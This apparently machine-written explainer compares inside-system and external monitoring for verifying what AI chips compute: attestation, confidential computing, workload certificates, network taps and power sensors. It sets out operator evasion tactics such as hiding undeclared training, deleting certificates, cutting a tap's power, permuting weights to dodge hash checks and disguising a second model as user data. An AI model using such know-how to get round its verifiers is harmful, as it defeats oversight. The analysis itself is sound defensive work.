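# Monitoring AI Systems from Inside and from Outside: Trade-offs in Verifying What a Deployed Model Computed

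## What is verified, and what counts as inside or outside the system

AI compute verification means checking which computations a set of AI chips carried out, without relying on the word of the party that runs them. Interest in it comes largely from arms control. If two rival states, or a regulator and a company, agree on rules for powerful AI systems, each side will want evidence that the other is following them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are a good place to look for this evidence because frontier AI often needs thousands of specialised chips, which outsiders can detect and count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. The field is young, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) warns that many of the devices it proposes have not yet been built or stress-tested.

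Suppose an operator runs a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and declares that all of them serve a single approved model to customers. A verifier who does not trust the operator has to check this claim. (Much of the literature calls the operator the "prover", a term from computer security.) The verifier needs evidence about the machines, because questioning the model through a customer account would settle little. As Baker and colleagues point out, this reveals nothing about uses that the operator keeps from the public, and an operator who recognises the test questions can arrange special answers for them.

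An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, often a graphics processing unit (GPU). The model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training runs huge amounts of data through the network and adjusts the weights. Inference is the later use of the finished weights, when the chips use them to turn a text request into a reply, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. An operator can run many copies of the same weights side by side, as when 10,000 chips serve "one model".

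Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a unit of 256 chips can produce about 385,000 tokens per second, extrapolating from figures that DeepSeek published for its own servers. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 15 million tokens per second, or 1.3 trillion a day, which is too many to recompute in full.

The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks and connected by cables and switches. Engineers call traffic between the building and the outside world north-south, and traffic among the machines inside it east-west. North-south links carry requests, replies and administrators' logins, which add up to little traffic. Cankaya allows 250 bytes per token, nearly all of it packaging. At that size, the replies from all 10,000 chips total about 30 gigabits per second, less than a third of the capacity of one 100-gigabit link. East-west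 traffic is far heavier because it includes the intermediate results that chips pass to each other when they share a computation.

The verifier cannot simply take copies of this traffic. It contains customers' conversations, and the weights are among the operator's most valuable secrets. Many proposals therefore rely on hashes. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a different one, and there is no known practical way to find other data that gives the same string. An operator who hands over a hash therefore commits to the original data and cannot substitute something else if the verifier later demands to see it. Until then, the verifier learns almost nothing about the contents.

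### Accuracy and completeness

An operator's declaration can be inaccurate or incomplete, and Baker and colleagues treat checking for each as a separate subgoal. The accuracy check (subgoal 1.A) tests whether a declared output came from the declared model and input. The completeness check (subgoal 2.A) tests whether known hardware ran anything the operator did not declare.

A verifier can check the accuracy of declared records by picking some at random and having trusted hardware repeat the computations, which should give the same results. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, and the repeated computation never lets a false record pass, then $k$ random picks catch at least one false record with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 picks, which catch misreporting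 of one record in a thousand with 96% probability. The probability does not depend on total volume, so it is the same for a million tokens a day as for a trillion.

Sampling from a list the operator supplies cannot show whether the list is complete, because a job the operator never recorded cannot be sampled. Suppose the operator serves the approved model on 9,000 chips, records every reply truthfully, and trains an undeclared model on the other 1,000. Every accuracy check will pass. Suppose instead that all 10,000 chips serve customers and the records cover every hour of every chip, but a third of the replies come from a model other than the one recorded. The recorded hours will match the hours available, and only an accuracy check will detect the false records.

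A completeness check needs a total that the operator's list must add up to. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe one such check, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator argues that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are equivalent to 500 chips running for the full 30 days.

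Whether that remainder matters depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and 500 chips for one month falls well short of that. But if the rule forbids any service from an unapproved model, 500 chips are more than enough to break it, since they would produce about 750,000 tokens per second at the throughput above. Every completeness check has a size below which it cannot detect computation, so a report that "nothing else ran" is not very informative unless the verifier states that size.

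An operator determined to cheat will target the weaker of the two checks. As Baker and colleagues note, the chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance that the weaker check catches it, rather than the average of the two.

Neither check shows that the declared model is safe. Here, "approved" means that some authority examined the model earlier and allowed its use, and the verifier only confirms that this is the model in use. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluations so immature that many important properties may be impossible to verify even when the model's identity is certain. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, verifying that the declared models, data and code have the required properties is a further subgoal, 1.B.

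How people use the model also matters. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, regards the covert use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to defend against. An operator who ran a disinformation campaign on the approved model and recorded it faithfully would pass both checks, so someone would have to screen the text itself to detect the misuse. The 10,000-chip case excludes Subgoal 2.B, the search for hidden data centres, because it assumes that the verifier knows where the chips are.

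### Inside and outside, by dependence

The system here is everything the operator uses to do the declared work: the AI chips, the servers that host them, the switches that connect them, the software and the cryptographic keys. A monitor is in-system if its readings depend on any of these, and external if it can produce its readings and deliver them to the verifier without relying on them.

A monitor is in-system if someone could change its reading by rewriting any of the system's software, reconfiguring any of its devices or stealing any of its keys, while the thing being measured stays the same. That thing could be the computation, the light in a fibre or the current in a power cable. The definition holds it fixed because every monitor, inside or outside, depends on the system for something to measure.

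Physical distance is a poor guide to whether a monitor is inside or outside the system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for a "guarantee processor", a second chip that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data going to and from it. Although the two chips may be centimetres apart, the guarantee processor can be external if it has its own circuits, software and keys. A file that the operator's servers write and send to another continent is still in-system. Baker and colleagues use the more common division into on-chip and off-chip mechanisms, which usually gives the same answer as the dependence test. The two differ on equipment that is separate from the AI chips but belongs to the operator's system. Cankaya and colleagues come closer to the dependence test in their design for a monitoring device, where they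 colour each component according to which side relies on it to behave correctly.

The definition covers readings, and a conclusion drawn from an external reading can still be compromised. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the current inside it. The measurement requires no cooperation from the operator, but interpreting it depends on a statistical model fitted to recordings of permitted, declared work. This gives the operator partial control over the standard of comparison, which they can corrupt by secretly training an AI model during the recording. The monitor may then miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work.

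The terms "in-band" and "out-of-band" sound like "inside" and "outside" the system, but they refer to whether monitoring data travels over the network that carries the ordinary work or over a separate one. For example, many servers contain a small management processor that reports temperature and power draw over its own network. This monitoring is out-of-band but still in-system, because the operator controls the firmware.

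White-box and black-box refer to how much of the model a monitor has access to. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, uses "white-box" for monitoring a model's activations (the intermediate numbers of its computation) rather than its written reasoning. A program on the operator's servers that records activations is white-box and in-system. The operator's log of requests and replies is black-box and also in-system. A device on the cables that carry activations between chips would be white-box and external.

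Whether an auditor is internal or external depends on who employs them, not on where the monitor is. An external auditor may have to rely entirely on a monitor inside the system, and a company's own compliance staff may use a monitor outside the system.

### Four hard cases

An operator's log that goes to an outside auditor is still an in-system monitor, however independent the auditor is, because editing the logging software changes the log even when the computation stays the same. If the operator commits to each day's log by handing over a hash of it, it can no longer rewrite last month's entries, but the hash doesn't correct entries that were false when the software wrote them or restore ones that were never written. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports that many AI companies already run classifiers over their own inference traffic to catch prohibited uses. It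 argues that adding AI research to the list of prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but that proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be hard.

Cankaya still gives the log a modest role as a "manifest", a set of labels that match stretches of traffic to requests. The verifier uses the labels to find the traffic for a request, then tests them against hashes that a separate device computed. A false label would fail that test, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the operator to write the log honestly.

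A report signed by the chip itself (an attestation) is harder to classify as inside or outside the system, because the operator may be unable to alter it. The chip's maker put the signing key there, and a valid signature shows that nobody changed the report on its way to the verifier. But the key and the circuits that compile the report are part of the chip being checked, and someone who stole the key could change the report without changing the computation. Attestation is therefore in-system, in the sense that the evidence is only as trustworthy as the parts of the system that produce it, whether or not the operator controls them. For a chip, that trust extends to its designers, its factory and everyone else in the supply chain. Two companies under one legal system might accept that, but Cankaya doubts that rival states would, because each would suspect the vendor of failing to resist foreign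 governments or its own.

A network tap can be external even when it sits inside the operator's building. A tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a link, and the one that Cankaya and colleagues propose could sit deep in the facility, after the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. It computes hashes in its own hardware and sends them out over a fibre that the operator can watch but not alter. This tap is external because rewriting the operator's software might change the traffic, but it would not change the hashes the tap computes for the same traffic.

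The tap is external only if the operator cannot run a cable around it or open its case, which is why Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the cabling and of everyone who enters the building. According to Cisco's documentation, a tap will usually keep passing traffic even if it stops working or loses power. Network engineers value this, but it means the operator could cut the tap's power and keep serving customers unobserved, so the verifier has to treat a gap in the stream of hashes as a finding in itself. Even with a well-guarded tap, the verifier depends on the operator to keep the data behind the hashes. If the operator cannot produce that data on demand, the verifier knows that the operator failed the challenge but not what the traffic was.

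The last case is a network switch that exports copies of its traffic, which many switches can already do. Microsoft's *Determine traffic mirroring methods to use* distinguishes between a mirror port, to which the switch copies traffic from some of its other interfaces, and a tap, which a technician installs in the cable. A mirror port is in-system because whoever configures the switch decides what it copies. The network firm Beeks notes in *Traffic Mirroring using Optical Taps* that an optical tap does not depend on the switch's capacity or configuration.

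Cankaya discusses a more ambitious version, the "tapswitch", whose maker alters the switching chip so that it sends samples of its traffic to a monitoring interface. Its advantage is coverage. The fastest links inside many racks are copper, so they can't be tapped by simply splitting light, which is what makes optical taps cheap. But only the vendor can modify its proprietary chip. This monitor is separate equipment under the off-chip criterion, because it is not part of any AI chip, but it is in-system under the dependence test, because the same silicon that moves the operator's data also determines what the verifier sees. It does not depend on the AI chips or their servers, however, so an intruder who took over all 10,000 of them would still not control the copies. Because dependence is a matter of degree, it helps to name the part that a reading depends on.

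### The trade-off as its proponents state it

Baker and colleagues say that on-chip mechanisms offer "maximal transparency" into what the chips compute because they can access code and data directly. Every other method observes the chips "from the outside" and infers their behaviour from measurements or staff disclosures, which leaves room for error and evasion. But they also argue that on-chip verification raises a security concern, because the same chips do the work and check it. A flaw in the silicon may also be impossible to repair. At the $30,000 per chip that they use for illustration, replacing the hardware in the running case would cost $300 million. Separate devices can be added to existing chips, and their designers can optimise them for security alone.

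The same trade-off arises in monitoring ordinary processors. Biswas, Berbrich and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled, Real-Time, Multi-Modal Program Execution State Monitoring*, built a monitor that follows a program from outside the processor, accepting lower visibility in return for stronger isolation. Reconstructing single instructions from the power draw of a fast modern processor is not feasible, so the monitor recognises blocks of thousands of instructions instead. In a small trial on one benchmark program, it located the program's position with 83.3% accuracy in three normal runs and detected both anomalous runs. One of its data streams comes from the processor's own performance counters, so the monitoring is not purely external.

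The trade-off varies among outside monitors because some leave the verifier more to infer than others. With a power meter, the verifier has to infer nearly everything. A tap on the right cable reads actual data, and Baker and colleagues say in a footnote that network taps, like on-chip mechanisms, offer full transparency into the code and data that chips exchange. The verifier still has to infer what happened between messages, and how much that is depends on where in the network the tap sits. Cankaya and colleagues say that a tap at the edge of the building is meant to stop the results of a covert workload from leaving, and that it does not directly prevent the workload itself.

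## What a monitor inside the system can record

When one of the 10,000 chips answers a customer, four parts of the system can leave a record: the serving software, the driver that passes work to the chip, the firmware that manages the chip from within, and the chip's own signing hardware. The deeper in the system a record is made, the fewer components the operator could rewrite to falsify it, but the harder it is to read. A serving log contains whole conversations, while a report signed by the chip consists mostly of hashes.

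### Logs, counters and firmware

A serving log typically contains the request, the reply, the time and the name of the model. It is the best record for spotting misuse of an approved model, because an auditor can read the text. But the model's name is only a label that the serving software writes, and nothing guarantees that it matches the weights on the chip.

Signing the entries doesn't fix this if the operator holds the key. In *EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI services whose answers others can reproduce exactly, the operator signs a receipt for each request. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the output, plus a model identifier, which is still only the operator's claim. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signed records of language-model requests, acknowledges that a signature tying a request to an output doesn't prove exactly which model ran.

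The driver, one level down, is the software through which a server controls its chips. Every program and block of data the server sends to a chip goes through the driver. The driver also reads the chip's counters of its own activity, such as how busy the chip has been and how much memory is in use. These counters measure how much work a chip did but reveal little about what the work was. A chip serving an unapproved model of the same size and design as the approved one would produce much the same numbers.

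That makes counters useful mainly for compute accounting. Baker and colleagues remark that a verifier who trusted on-chip performance counters would not need outside sensors to estimate compute use. But the numbers reach the verifier through a driver and an operating system that the operator can modify. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want the hardware itself to produce verifiable reports of the compute used, and the building blocks they list in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* include secure meters and counters that can only go up.

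What a counter-reading program can record also depends on where it runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes reading the entire 16-megabyte window of control and status registers on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, from the host server, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads (about 333,000) returned a non-zero value. With the chip's confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 fields still gave a value. NVIDIA does not publish what most of these registers do, so it is unclear how many would interest an auditor. Still, a monitor on the host loses access to most of these values when the operator turns this mode on, and would have to move inside the protected area.

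Firmware is the software that runs on a chip's small control processors. On the H100, one of these processors handles start-up and allocates resources. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send it. Firmware on this processor could log those commands even if the operator had tampered with the operating system, but the log would be reliable only if the firmware were genuine.

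### Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

Secure boot is a chain of checks that stops a chip from running firmware nobody has approved. It uses digital signatures: the holder of a private key signs a file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key made the signature and that the file has not changed since. As Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, the H100 starts up as follows:

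1. A small security processor starts from code fixed in the silicon. That code checks NVIDIA's signature on the processor's own firmware.
2. The driver supplies the first piece of firmware for the control processor. The security processor copies it and checks its signature before letting it run.
3. This first piece loads the main firmware into the chip's memory, checks it and starts it.

The operator's driver supplies some of these files, but a modified file would fail its check. The chain guarantees that the chip runs NVIDIA's firmware, but not that this firmware keeps records for a verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who does not trust the vendor could take over firmware approval, with the vendor's old keys revoked.

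Secure boot gives an outsider no evidence that it took place. Attestation supplies that evidence. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic form as

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\mathrm{Hash}(\text{Code}),\ \text{nonce})$$

where $sk$ is a private key that the hardware protects and the nonce is a random number that the verifier picks afresh for each request. Without the nonce, an operator could keep a good report from Monday and present it again on Friday, after changing the software.

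On the H100, the private key comes from a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip's fuses during manufacture. At start-up the chip combines this secret with measurements (hashes) of its firmware to derive the key that signs reports. The verifier's program then does four things:

1. It follows a chain of five certificates from the chip's key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case the driver supplies a false one.
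2. It asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
3. It requests the signed report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
4. It fetches a signed list of the expected hashes from NVIDIA and compares the two.

So the verifier relies on NVIDIA for the key, the revocation check and the expected values. For states that distrust the chip's designer, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides produce the expected values together by emulating a compliant start-up in a protected environment.

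The 64 records describe the chip's firmware and settings, which are the same whatever model someone later loads. A chip can therefore give the same report whether it serves the approved model or another one. To get evidence about the model, the verifier needs a trustworthy program that handles the weights, and confidential computing provides a place to run one.

Cloud servers usually run virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical server and are managed by a program called a hypervisor. In confidential computing, the server's main processor (the CPU) encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system has. The CPU also signs a measurement of the software the virtual machine contained at launch.

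The GPU joins this protected zone in stages. The driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on secret session keys with the GPU. The driver then encrypts each block of data and puts it in a shared staging area. The GPU fetches the block, decrypts it and stores it in a region of its memory that a firewall blocks the host from accessing. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the remote party checks the CPU's measurement and the GPU's report together, and the GPU releases its session keys only once the whole chain is valid.

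Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. In verification, however, the operator may both own the servers and write the software in the virtual machine, so confidential computing helps the verifier only if the verifier and operator agree in advance on what that software is. Both can inspect the program, and the signed measurement later shows that this program, and no other, started in the virtual machine. The encryption hides the operator's work from every monitor on the host, but an agreed monitor inside the virtual machine gives the verifier evidence without revealing the weights.

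### One request through a workload certificate

A workload certificate is a signed record of how a chip produced a particular result. Before a customer sends the model a request, the authority that approved the model records the hash of its weights, $H_M$, and the operator and verifier agree on a serving program with hash $H_C$. When the machine starts, that program reads the weights file inside the confidential virtual machine, hashes it and loads it onto the GPU. Duddu and He do this only at start-up. The program also creates a signing key $k$, which the attestation report certifies as belonging to this launch of this program.

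The steps for the request itself can follow *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for scoring funding applications:

1. The request arrives encrypted. The program decrypts it, adds the operator's standing instructions to the model, and hashes the full input to get $H_I$.
2. The model writes the summary, and the program hashes it to get $H_O$.
3. The program adds the time $t$ and signs the certificate $C = \mathrm{Sign}_k(H_M, H_C, H_I, H_O, t)$.
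4. The summary goes to the customer and the certificate to the verifier.

The verifier checks the signature, traces $k$ through the attestation report to genuine hardware running the agreed program, and confirms that $H_M$ is the approved hash. The verifier never sees the lease or the weights. If the verifier later picks this request for an accuracy check, the operator has to produce an input and an output that match $H_I$ and $H_O$.

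If the hardware and the program are sound, the certificate proves that the agreed program, running with the approved weights, took this input and produced this summary. The condition on the program is demanding because $H_M$ and $H_C$ are both computed at start-up, so neither would change if an intruder later replaced the weights in memory. The verifier has to read the code and be satisfied that it offers no way to do this.

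The certificate also doesn't show that the model would give the same summary again. Language models often choose their words partly at random, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a third party may then be unable to reproduce an output from the recorded input. The signature still ties each output to a particular state of the machine. The paper's experiment used a synthetic record and a placeholder in place of the model's hash, so it supports the signing procedure but provides little evidence about real models.

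$H_M$ is more useful if it also appears in the result of a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading a model, the test code and the test data into protected hardware, running the tests there and publishing the signed results in a public registry. Scher and Thiergart suggest authenticating a model by confirming that the same code and weights run during evaluation and deployment. If the lease certificate and the test result contain the same $H_M$, the customer got the model that the auditors tested.

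### Certificates that the operator deleted or never made

Like the operator's own list of jobs, a set of certificates can be incomplete even if every certificate in it is authentic, because a signature only authenticates the record it is attached to. If 1,000 of the chips boot with ordinary software and train an undeclared model, they leave no certificates to check. The operator could also run the agreed program on every chip and then discard the certificates for an afternoon it wants to hide.

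Gaps in the record of a single run are fairly easy to detect. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a prototype test environment for regulators that numbers the entries in its record and links them in a chain of hashes, so removing one from the middle breaks the chain. But the operator can still withhold an entire chain or never start one.

Baker and colleagues outline a fuller answer that begins with permanent secure boot. Hardware often lets its owner switch secure boot off. A firmware update could remove that option on the AI chips and the CPUs that direct them, so that both would run only system software that makes certificates. Vendors have tried to remove the option before, but their attempts had exploitable flaws. As a backup, a hardware counter would advance on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. If either measure works, the operator can no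 longer secretly run a chip without certificates.

Deletion then needs its own remedy, and they list several that a verifier could combine:

- **Counting in storage.** Each chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage that can only go up. The verifier requests the signed count, with a nonce, and compares it with the number received.
- **Counting in memory.** A chip that never loses power can keep the certificates in ordinary memory. To confirm that it stayed on, the verifier gives it a password at start-up and asks for it back later.
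- **Compute accounting.** Each certificate includes the chip-hours behind it. Certificates from 9,000 chips over 30 days add up to 6.48 million chip-hours out of 7.2 million, and the missing 720,000 correspond to the 1,000 silent chips.
- **Licensing.** A chip limits its own functions unless it regularly receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

If a reply averages 500 tokens, the running case produces about 30,000 replies a second, so the count could reach nearly 8 million per chip in a month. Baker and colleagues mention burning fuses as one way to store the count, but a chip that burned a fuse for every reply would soon run out, so each certificate would probably have to cover a batch of replies. The weakness of the accounting method is that it requires the true number of chips and a defence against overclocking, which lets a chip do more work per hour than its rated speed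 implies.

The operator might also connect a chip that doesn't follow the protocol to others that do, and exchange unlogged data through it. Baker and colleagues propose that each compliant chip require a certificate from its neighbours before working with them, or that the CPU in charge list every chip in the group on the certificate.

### What never leaves the chip

The reason to monitor from inside is that much of a computation is invisible from outside. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran a model with 27 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA B300, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation. It served 128 requests at once, producing one token for each per step. In the simplest configuration, the chip sent about 512 bytes back to the host at each step. At one byte per parameter, it had to read roughly 27 billion bytes of weights to produce that output.

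A device on the link between chip and host would capture the 512 bytes. The weights and the programs that run on the chip (called kernels) also cross that link when the server loads them, but they are encrypted in confidential mode. Most of the intermediate values never cross it. A monitor inside the system can in principle read all three. The weights identify the model, the kernels help to show whether the chip is training or serving, and the intermediate values show what the model computed between input and output. Scher and Thiergart describe a related use, in which a secure processor takes snapshots of an AI chip's memory and compares them with the declared workload.

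Access to memory is only useful if the monitor can tell what it is looking at. Take two successive layers of a network, which compute $y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights and $\phi$ acts on each number separately. Anyone can shuffle the rows of $W_1$ with a permutation $P$ and undo the shuffle in $W_2$:

$$(W_2 P^{\top})\,\phi(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$$

Some ways of shuffling a network's weights change their hash without changing the network's behavior. A monitor searching memory for a known forbidden model by its hash would miss the shuffled copy.

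An operator can also leave the approved weights in place as a decoy. In the protocol that Baker and colleagues sketch, the operator declares which memory locations hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The approved weights could sit in the declared location with the correct hash while the program uses a second model disguised as users' data. The monitor therefore has to check that the computation uses the declared weights. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at how the code is organised and how data moves. In training, for instance, chips repeatedly combine their results in a way that involves the weights. Baker and colleagues list verifying code and the location of models and data "despite any potential obfuscation" as an open research problem.

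The problem is smaller when both sides have read the exact serving program and the hardware will run nothing else, since the verifier then knows from the code where the weights go. This arrangement suits the 10,000-chip case reasonably well, though each software update would need a new review. It is much less suitable for training and research, because the code there changes constantly and is one of the operator's secrets.

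### What current chips offer

The basic features are on the market. NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with the H100 generation, and Baker and colleagues report that Huawei, Graphcore and Google have implemented or announced their own versions. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only two cloud companies, Microsoft and Google, had H100s in production in this mode. A year later, Duddu and He described confidential computing with GPU support as readily available from those two and Amazon. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing implementations in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

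Coverage is less complete when one model runs across several chips, as the largest models do. The H100's confidential mode does not protect NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs, but Blackwell chips encrypt it. On a B300 server with eight GPUs, Yin and Wang (who work for Phala, a confidential-computing vendor) ran protected groups of two GPUs. They also started groups of four but did not test a workload on them, and a software bug blocked their test of all eight.

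Even where the groups work, attestation covers only part of the system. A customer on the B300 can verify the CPU's measurement, the GPUs' reports and the state of the links, but not the program that configures the switches between the GPUs or the routing tables that determine where GPU traffic can go. Whoever runs the host controls both. If several GPUs worked on the lease summary, attestation would not establish where they could send their intermediate results.

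Sources also disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says the B100 does, though its authors could not get one in confidential mode to test. Yin and Wang say a firewall protects the GPU's memory and the contents are not encrypted. Calculations on their B300 ran at almost full speed in confidential mode, which is consistent with their account but does not prove it. The difference matters to a verifier mostly if someone with physical access to the hardware might try to read the memory.

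Workload certificates are at the prototype stage. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version from 2023. The KNOX prototype, which Duddu and colleagues built on an Intel CPU and an H100, signs hashes of the weights, the input and the output together with the GPU's attestation. Its security depends on Intel and NVIDIA being trustworthy and on nobody physically attacking the machine. The second is a strong assumption when the operator owns the building. Certificates that also rule out omissions are further away because they would need permanent secure boot that serves a verifier, protected certificate counts and licensing tied to certificates, all of which are still proposals.

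## When monitoring changes the computation or the reading

Workload certificates depend on confidential mode, which encrypts data on its way to the chip. Encryption takes time, so a data centre that issues certificates may answer its customers more slowly than one that doesn't. Such an unintended change to the system, caused by monitoring, is called perturbation. The term also covers distortion of the monitor's readings by the system. A busy server may leave a logging program too little processor time to take its readings on schedule, or a short burst of work may be lost when a sensor averages its readings.

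Deliberate compromise can look the same in the record as unintended perturbation. A gap in a power log might mean that the server was overloaded or that the operator deleted an hour of data. One way to tell them apart is to run the same monitor on a machine that the verifier controls. An unintended error should appear there too, at about the same size.

Monitoring can in principle change a computation's results as well as its speed. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. If a monitor's delays lead the serving software to group requests differently, the chip may add the same numbers in another order, and the model may occasionally output a different word. This matters to a verifier who later repeats the computation and expects an identical reply.

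### What built-in power readings leave out

Most AI chips measure their own power draw. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked these readings on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, from the first generation that offered them up to the H100. They ran a program that switched each GPU between heavy work and idling at a chosen rate, and recorded the power reported by nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line monitoring tool. On the 20 GPUs they could physically access, they also wired a meter between the power supply and the GPU and took 5,000 readings a second.

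On the A100, the H100's predecessor, nvidia-smi reported a new power figure every 100 milliseconds, but each figure covered only 25 of those milliseconds and missed whatever the GPU did in the other 75. The H100's "instant" setting behaved the same way. In one test, the same short program on an A100 appeared to draw anywhere from 80 to 200 watts, depending on how its bursts lined up with the sensor's window. The H100's default setting averages over a full second, so it can't show when a burst happened or how high it went.

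NVIDIA's documentation listed the power readings as accurate to within 5 watts. The actual error was usually within 5 percent, or up to 35 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts, probably because the sensor relies on small resistors that vary from card to card. On any one card, though, the reported power rose almost exactly in line with the true power, so calibrating the card once would remove most of this error.

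Timing causes larger errors when someone adds up the readings to calculate energy. When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary benchmark programs once each and used the readings without correction, the energy figures were off by 39% on average. They reduced the error to 5% by repeating each program for several seconds, inserting short delays so that the sensor's window fell on different parts of the work, and discarding the first readings. Someone measuring their own program can do this, but a verifier can't ask the operator to run every customer's request 32 times. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external power meter, adds that researchers have lengthened their test programs by several orders of magnitude to suit slow built-in sensors. This changes the computation being measured and can make it less realistic than a normal run.

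More recent checks suggest that built-in sensors track power well under steady load. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) compared them with external readings on two NVIDIA GPU models and found a nearly perfect linear relationship, with a constant offset for the power drawn by the rest of the server.

But a good sensor doesn't guarantee a good log. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated external meter to a server with four H100s and trained 500 image-recognition networks on one of the chips. Their program polled nvidia-smi ten times a second. In 39% of the epochs (passes through the training data), it got ten readings or fewer, although those epochs lasted 11.8 seconds on average and should have produced about 118. The few readings it got indicated low power, even though the chip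 was training. The epoch-by-epoch correlation with the external meter was only 0.64. In a smaller follow-up, the team read the power directly from NVML, the software library underneath nvidia-smi, and the correlation rose to 0.99. Apparently, nvidia-smi had been losing the sensor's readings.

Software can also improve on what the chip reports. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, switched AMD chips between idleness and full load every second. On the MI250X, the reported power is a running average that takes a few seconds to show the full step, so it never reached the true value before the load dropped again. The same chip also keeps a running total of the energy it has used, $E$, and updates it every millisecond. Dividing the change in that total by the time between two readings gives

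$$P_i \approx \frac{E_i - E_{i-1}}{\Delta t}$$

and this followed the bursts closely. The limit was then the team's own software, which had 24 sensors to read on each server and began to miss changes when a full cycle of work and idleness took less than about 4 milliseconds. Collecting all this slowed the work by less than 1%, provided that they reserved processor cores for the purpose.

Measuring language models requires this finer resolution because they take 10 to 100 milliseconds to generate each token, so a one-second average blends at least ten steps of a reply. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) therefore relies on NVIDIA's energy counter and uses the averaged power readings only as a rough diagnostic.

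### What confidential mode costs

The slowdown from confidential mode depends mainly on how much data has to move between the server's main processor and the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on H100s. The loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs, because the GPU then spends a smaller share of its time waiting for encrypted data. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would lose the output of 400 to 800 of them.

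Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a much less favourable case, a single H100 that kept swapping different language models in and out of memory. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so turning the mode on reduced throughput by 31–41%. Every swap sends a whole file of weights through the encryption. A data centre that serves one approved model rarely loads weights, so the 4–8% figure is the better guide there, but an operator who shares a few chips among dozens of models would have good reason to object to confidential mode.

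The average loss of throughput may also understate the loss at busy times. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput, but the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. An operator who buys chips for the busiest hour of the day might therefore need more spare capacity than the average loss would require.

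Attestation itself seems to cause almost none of this slowdown. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds an attestation layer to a confidential virtual machine and reports no slowdown in inference beyond that of the confidential machine alone. The developers were testing their own system, but the result is plausible because the layer doesn't otherwise interfere with inference.

The performance overhead of encryption is also falling. According to Cankaya, Blackwell chips can encrypt data on the link without the H100's staging area, but only if the server's main processor also supports this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that, with software and configuration changes, confidential inference performs almost as well as ordinary inference.

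### How an honest error becomes a hiding place

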